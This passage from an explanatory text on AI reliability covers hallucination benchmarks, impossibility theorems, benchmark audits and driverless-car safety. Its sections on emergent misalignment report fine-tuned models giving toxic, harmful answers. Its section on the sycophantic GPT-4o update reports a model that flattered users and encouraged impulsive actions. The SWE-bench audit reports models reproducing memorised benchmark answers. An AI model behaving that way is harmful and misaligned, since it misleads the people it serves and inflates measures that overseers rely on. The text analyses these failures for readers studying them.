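which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points. Someone who is 80 percent sure would lose a point on average by answering, and should abstain. The authors want the penalty added to the main tests that developers already compete on, since a separate test of hallucination would carry little weight beside them.

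### Hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50 percent. The October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

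The table compares three models. Where the company's pages give only two of the figures, simple arithmetic supplies the others, marked "about".

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version of the test) | 57% | about 37% | 20 | about 86% |

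Claude Fable 5.1 answered about nine percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. A test that counted only right answers would still rank Claude Fable 5.1 first, which is the effect that Kalai and colleagues describe.

A low hallucination rate is not enough to show that a model knows the answers, because a model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the October list, at 4 percent, but the lowest rate on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show a milder form of this tradeoff. According to a summary titled *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model gave wrong answers to 12.1 percent of a set of multilingual factual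 questions and answered "Unsure" to 55.2 percent.

Results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models had a net score above zero, and that the best scored 13. The best score in October 2026 was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that were too easy for newer models. The remaining questions are still difficult and specialized, so the results don't show how often a chatbot will be wrong about everyday questions, such as how to cook a dish.

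### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much more general claim that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They consider a world in which every question has a single correct answer, and count a model as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong.

Their proof starts with a list of models, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, which includes every model at every stage of its training. A second list contains all possible questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The correct answer to s₀ is defined as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s answer, and so on down the lists, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the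 list. Then h₅, for example, is wrong about s₅ and every later question. Putnam used the same method to construct a sequence that defeats a given computable predictor.

The theorem is correct, but it implies little about real questions, because its "correct answers" are constructed only to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but they do not show that the answers to questions about medicine or history contradict the models in this way. The proof shows that each model is wrong under some set of answers, much as the textbook no-free-lunch theorem shows that each algorithm fails on some problem.

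The definition also counts abstention as hallucination, so "I don't know" is a hallucination if the correct answer is "Paris". This is why Xu and colleagues can call hallucination inevitable, while Kalai and colleagues, who don't count abstention as hallucination, call it inevitable only for base models.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still hardly ever fail. Infinitely many questions are more than a million characters long, for example, but almost nobody asks one. They accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing one set of correct answers on which every possible model fails infinitely often. They also prove that, for any set of correct answers, a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination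 as small as one likes, provided something is known about how long the questions tend to be. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limits of computation.

This refutes the practical argument from computability, but "enough" data may be a very large amount. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about what the correct answers are, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to questions outside the training data. Their guarantee therefore needs data that cover nearly everything people will ask. With such data, the share of facts seen only once would also shrink towards zero, and so would the lower bound on errors about birthdays. Real training text comes nowhere near this coverage for obscure facts.

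### Systematic and inconsistent errors

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date each time it answered the question about Kalai's birthday, whereas its errors in counting Ds were fairly consistent. Asking a model the same question several times can therefore expose a guess, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each task and split its error into two parts:

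error = bias² + variance.

Bias here means the error of the model's average result, not inductive bias. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error the error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Programming tasks show how this works, because each attempt either passes or fails a set of automatic checks. Suppose a model passes one check in 60 percent of its attempts. Its average result is 0.6, where 1 would be perfect, so the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 0.40, which is the failure rate, and the incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 60 percent. For a check that the model always fails, the whole error is bias and the incoherence is zero. (On a single check, incoherence always equals the pass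 rate. A model that passes 95 percent of the time scores 95 percent, so a high figure is not necessarily a bad sign.)

Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors were more inconsistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more than the median amount of reasoning or number of actions were clearly more inconsistent than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

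The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

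Inconsistent errors matter more in long tasks because they accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 99 percent, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The model will complete a 22-step task about 80 percent of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. Someone who needs it to succeed 80 percent of the time can therefore use it only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

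Averaging several answers reduces this kind of error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but the bias did not change. An agent can't use this method for actions it can't undo, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Their evidence is limited for such a broad forecast. The models date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers, with little difference between what the developers rewarded and what they wanted. The researchers expect systematic error to dominate where the reward is badly chosen.

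### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model designed for programming.

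The experiment had two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so the cause was not simply more training on code. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational did not change either, so the security holes alone cannot explain the effect, and the apparent purpose of the code must have mattered.

The result may arise because more than one rule fits the fine-tuning examples. A model could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or it could learn to harm the person who asks. The examples contain only programming requests, so they don't distinguish the two rules, just as the training levels in CoinRun did not distinguish getting the coin from running right. Presenting the code as educational makes the second rule a poor fit, because the answer gives the person what they wanted.

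The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. On this view, the model loses some of what held back behaviour already present, rather than learning anything new about harming people. The controls are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since fine-tuning on secure code or on educational examples should have eroded the safety training too. A more careful version would have to explain why some examples erode it and others do not.

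### The over-flattering update to GPT-4o

Changing a model's rewards can also have unexpected effects. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

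OpenAI published a fuller account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward, during reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the goblins, people had chosen a score that favoured behaviour nobody had asked for.

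The results of OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour before the release were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. It had the same weakness as testing a pneumonia network on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

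Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against good test results and satisfied users, and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was only partly unforeseen. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But they had not developed a test for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

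After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when other measurements looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback, because it expected that some problems would still appear only in use.

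## What a test score guarantees

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had good test results, and the X-ray networks that recognised the hospital did well on held-out images. Test scores can still support a precise guarantee about a rule's average error, even if nobody understands how the rule works. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and it doesn't cover any single prediction.

### Hoeffding's bound for one fixed rule

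Suppose an engineer has finished training a spam filter and tries it on n new e-mails. Its true error is the probability that it misclassifies an e-mail from the same source, and its measured error is the share of the n e-mails it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²).

For 95 percent confidence, she sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 e-mails, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the filter gets 300 of them wrong, its measured error is 3 percent, and the 95 percent confidence range for its true error is about 1.6 to 4.4 percent. The confidence level describes how reliable the method is over many tests. If many engineers ran such tests, on average at least 95 percent of them would get a range that contains the true error.

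The derivation starts from the same inequality as the bound for a finite hypothesis class. If D is the amount by which the true error exceeds the measured one, then for every positive η

E[exp(ηnD)] ≤ exp(η²n/8).

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most A reaches a level B with probability at most A/B. The probability that D is at least t is therefore at most exp(η²n/8 − ηnt). This bound is smallest when η = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which gives the factor of 2.

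The formula does not include the size of the model, so a network with a billion adjustable numbers needs no more test cases than a filter with two bags of words. The bound for a finite hypothesis class grows with the number of rules because training picks a rule using the same data used to measure its error, whereas here the rule is fixed before the test starts. The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because a test measures a rule's error without reducing it. If the labels had no pattern, the test would correctly show an error near 50 percent.

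Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, a true error rate near 50 percent. When errors are rarer, results vary less from test to test, so the usual statistical formula gives a narrower range. For 300 errors in 10,000 e-mails, that range is about 2.7 to 3.3 percent.

### What the bound requires

The guarantee depends on the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose a test contains 10,000 X-rays from 500 patients, and the model gets either all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. The test then has only 500 independent results, and the margin is about 6 percentage points instead of 1.4. If later cases come from a different distribution, such as a new hospital's X-rays, the bound does not apply.

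The labels also have to be correct. If 3 percent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect yes-or-no classifier has a measured error of 3 percent, while one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes has a measured error of zero. Adding more cases with the same share of wrong labels reduces the random variation in the estimate but does not remove this bias.

Finally, nobody may use the test to choose the rule. If an engineer picks the best of 1,000 finished models, the margin on 10,000 cases widens only from 1.4 to 2.3 points, because the 5 percent risk has to be divided among the models. Using earlier scores to build new rules can do much more harm. Suppose she takes 1,000 yes-or-no rules, each with a fixed but random pattern of answers. She sees their scores but no test labels, and she reverses every rule that gets fewer than half of the 10,000 test cases right. The rules now beat chance on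 the test by about 0.4 points on average. If she combines them by majority vote, the combined rule gets about 60 percent of the test right but does no better than chance on new cases.

Engineers rarely overfit a test this badly, and Recht and colleagues found little sign of it when they re-made the ImageNet test.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, did not meet two of these conditions. It contains 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix. Automatic tests that the model can't see serve as the labels, and a fix counts as correct if it passes them.

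OpenAI assembled the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version to weed out unfair ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them.

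In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description did not specify. One repair had dealt with three separate faults, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the models covered only one. A further 5.1 percent had other flaws.

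The 59.4 percent is a share of the audited problems, all of which o3 had found difficult. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no honest solution could pass those, even a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 percent, not far above the best score at the time.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem and its repair when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required and the approximate software version that introduced it.

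Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. Leaks can also change the ranking, because a model that has memorized the original fix may use an arbitrary name that the tests require, while a model that is better at programming does not. Testing on more problems of the same kind would not correct either fault.

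OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers. OpenAI competes on such tests, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed". On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

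### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test may also find no errors at all. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5 percent. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model makes no errors on 10,000 test cases, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 0.03 percent (the rule of three). If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5 percent.

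Dangerous systems must have far lower failure rates. Under the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours requires about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one copy of the system about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies running at once about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a requirement ten times as strict. One copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

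They also examined two ways to reduce the testing required. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and just finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

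The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One can't safely assume independence without testing for it, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, that is a thousand times as often, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure. Voting among neural networks has the same problem,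 since a picture altered to fool one network often fools others.

A long record without failures supports only a weak prediction about future trials. If every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely beforehand, as Laplace assumed, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n also pass is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only slightly more than half when n is large. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

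### Driverless cars

Deaths on the road are rare enough per mile to cause the same problem. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

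That figure assumes no deaths. If one person died, the same claim would require about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 percent safer than people, researchers would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating it and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before their release.

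Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
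| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference. The advantage in injury crashes is smaller for rear-end collisions (48 percent) than at intersections (96 percent).

The human figures need adjusting before comparison because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the difference in the last row would be about 74 percent instead of 82, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, though Waymo researchers wrote them, such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Outside researchers found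 a somewhat smaller advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, puts Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report 68 percent below the human rate, over about 50 million miles. The institute also counted crashes by Cruise, Zoox and other companies, but could not calculate their rates because only Waymo's mileage was available.

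These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than the average driver would have been on the same streets. They do not yet show how the cars compare on deaths. The total is close to RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, but that applies only to a record without any deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying it has driven too few miles for a significant comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. That rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

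The figures also combine many versions of the software, while a statistical guarantee applies to one fixed rule. A new version could be worse than its predecessors. By the rule of three, it would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show from its own record that it beats the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's fleet covers millions of miles a week, so it could collect this evidence within weeks or months, but only by driving the new version on public roads. The cities in the comparison also have little snow, so driving more miles there would not measure how the cars perform in it.

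### Guarantees for single predictions

A low average error can hide a group of cases that a system always gets wrong. If 1 percent of patients have a rare condition, a model that misdiagnoses all of them and 1 percent of everyone else has an error of only about 2 percent. A test on 10,000 patients would include about 100 with the condition, enough to reveal the problem if someone counted their errors separately. But nobody lists every group in advance. For example, few people would have thought to test a football camera separately on bald officials.

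Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, attaches a guarantee to predictions by letting a model return a set of labels instead of one. It works with any classifier that assigns probabilities:

1. The engineer trains the classifier and sets aside some labelled cases that it has not seen, say 999.
2. For each of these cases, she computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
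3. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as her threshold.
4. For a new case, the system returns every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, so the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.55 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.15 for "ship", the system returns "dog or cat".

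The returned set contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. Adding the score of the new case's correct label to the other 999 gives 1,000 scores. If all 1,000 cases come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to hold any place in the order. The set misses the correct label only if the new score ranks above the 900th, which has a probability of at most 100/1,000. This reasoning doesn't depend on the classifier, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one, although its sets will contain so many labels that they are useless.

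The 90 percent is still an average over cases. The sets could contain the correct label for every patient without the rare condition and for no patient with it. An engineer who knows about a group can compute a separate threshold for it if she has enough labelled cases from that group. Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each input, so a patient could know that the set for someone exactly like her contains the correct label 90 percent of the time.

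Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can do this usefully without further assumptions. Suppose some method does guarantee 90 percent for every individual input, whatever the distribution. Take any input x, such as a photograph of a dog, and any label, however absurd, such as "ship". Suppose also that a second world is identical to the real one, except that photographs almost indistinguishable from x are always of ships. These photographs are so rare that a new case has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being one of them.

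In the second world, the correct label for x is "ship", so the method has to include "ship" in its set for x at least 90 percent of the time. But with 10,000 labelled cases, the chance that any of them comes from the tiny group is at most 1 in 100,000. If none does, the data are the same in both worlds, and so is the set. In the real world, the method must therefore also include "ship" for x at least 89.999 percent of the time, and making the group smaller brings this as close to 90 percent as we like. The same is true of every other label, so with 1,000 possible labels, the sets would contain about 900 of them on average. The method would do no better than one that ignores the photograph and includes each label with a probability of 90 percent.

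The proof resembles those of the no-free-lunch theorems, which also compare problems that differ only where there are no data. It requires that no single input be common enough to turn up repeatedly, a condition that photographs and most medical records meet. An engineer can avoid the proof's conclusion by assuming that very similar inputs have similar labels, which rules out the second world. But she can't confirm that assumption from her data, because they would almost certainly look the same if the assumption were false in a small enough region.

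## How engineers design for errors they cannot foresee

Engineers who build brakes, lifts or railway signals write down what the system must do, assign each requirement to a part and test the part against it, rather than relying on an average error rate alone. If the brakes must respond within a fifth of a second, engineers can identify the valve and code responsible and the test that checked them. But nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers have the system learn a rule from examples, and without a specification they can't check that rule the same way.

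Engineers can't apply their usual calculations for mechanical failure to learned models. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, gives the example of a train's steel axles, which break largely independently of one another, so engineers can calculate how much redundancy the train needs. A trained model usually repeats the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, and so does every copy of it. The chapter recommends treating a model as an unreliable component that may be wrong at any time for unknown reasons, and designing the rest of the system to cope with its mistakes.

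### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driving program controlled the car, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the program computed in the six seconds before the crash.

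| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
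| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time. But whenever the program changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not detect that she was moving sideways, so it predicted that she would stand still or travel along a lane as traffic does. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because its designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted a crossing only from her movement, after classifying her consistently as a pedestrian for some time.

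The program recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid false alarms, Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If the strongest braking it was allowed could no longer prevent a collision, it would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 1.2 seconds, as the program's later version could, would have reduced the impact speed to about 25 mph.

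(In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The child had minor injuries.)

In Tempe, the wavering classifications probably came from a learned component, since most driverless cars recognise objects that way. Programmers had written the rules that discarded the woman's tracking history, delayed the braking and prevented the car from braking merely to lessen the harm of a crash. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met jaywalkers and were trained to watch for them. When Uber later simulated the crash with newer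 software, the car identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo traces the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of its software (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

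One long-standing part of the software was meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was blocking the bus, so the taxi drove on to clear the road.

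Waymo's report does not identify the prediction method as learned, though companies commonly train such components on recorded traffic. The software ranked "don't block the bus" above "stay where you are", which engineers could correct directly, and the remedy reversed that ranking. Few people would have predicted this particular interaction. But school buses are a common hazard with well-known rules, so Waymo could have foreseen that changing the prediction method called for new tests around school buses.

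Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and reported that no collisions had resulted. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four more violations in Austin after the update. The release that Waymo blames may also explain only some of the earlier violations, because Blad reports that Atlanta's schools date their count of nine from May 2025, three months before that release.

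In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

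### Restricting the conditions of use

The simplest protection against unfamiliar conditions is to keep a system out of them. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. Uber's program would start only on roads that the company had mapped in advance. Uber also limited testing to 45 mph and excluded motorways, heavy rain and snow. These limits did not prevent the crash in Tempe, where the road and weather were within them and the unexpected element was a person. After the crash, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop with a limit of 25 mph, which leaves more time to react to surprises.

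Limits on where and when a system operates can take effect much faster than a repair. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls these limits an interim remedy, because the company had not yet developed a final one.

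Knowing when to lift a restriction is harder. That same month, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing motorway ramps and entered construction zones. Waymo limited motorway driving, improved the cars' response to closures and then relaxed the limits. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted motorway driving again until late June, by which time it had begun installing new software. The first correction had followed failures at closed ramps, and it did not prevent cars from entering construction zones by another route.

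Restrictions also cost money and inconvenience customers. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Topka (2025), an official at NHTSA, asked the company on 24 November 2025, in an e-mail titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused. The restriction would have prevented most of these errors without anyone having to understand them.

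### Abstaining when confidence is low

A restriction excludes whole categories of cases in advance, whereas abstention excludes individual ones as they arise. The system gives each prediction a confidence c(x) and answers only if it reaches some threshold t. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = P(c(x) ≥ t)

error when answering = P(wrong answer | c(x) ≥ t)

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans. It has high confidence on 800 and gets 1 percent of those wrong, and it has low confidence on the other 200 and gets 30 percent of those wrong. If it answers every time, it makes 8 + 60 = 68 mistakes, or 6.8 percent. If it abstains on the low-confidence scans, its coverage, the share of scans it answers, falls to 80 percent, and its error rate on those falls to 1 percent. Someone still has to read the other 200. If doctors do and get 10 percent of them wrong, the hospital makes 8 + 20 = 28 mistakes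 in total.

A confidence threshold helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If a new scanner causes the model to misread 30 percent of scans with high confidence, the threshold rejects none of those errors. The conformal method described in the last section sets a threshold with a guarantee, but the guarantee holds only for cases from the same source as the calibration data.

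A system that abstains also needs something safe to do instead of answering. A chatbot can reply "I don't know", but a car at 44 mph keeps moving while its program has no answer. Uber's program could label an object it couldn't classify as "other", but it then treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It would have been safer to assume that the object might move into the road, though the car would then have braked more often for harmless things.

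### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can check whether an input resembles the training data, rather than how confident the model is. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train that rejects very dark or blurred pictures and instead uses other sensors or slows down. A few fixed checks can catch problems that people have thought of. To catch others, engineers train a detector to recognise familiar inputs and reject everything else.

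Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They required its error to approach the lowest possible for its hypothesis class as the number of examples grows, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up later. They proved that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

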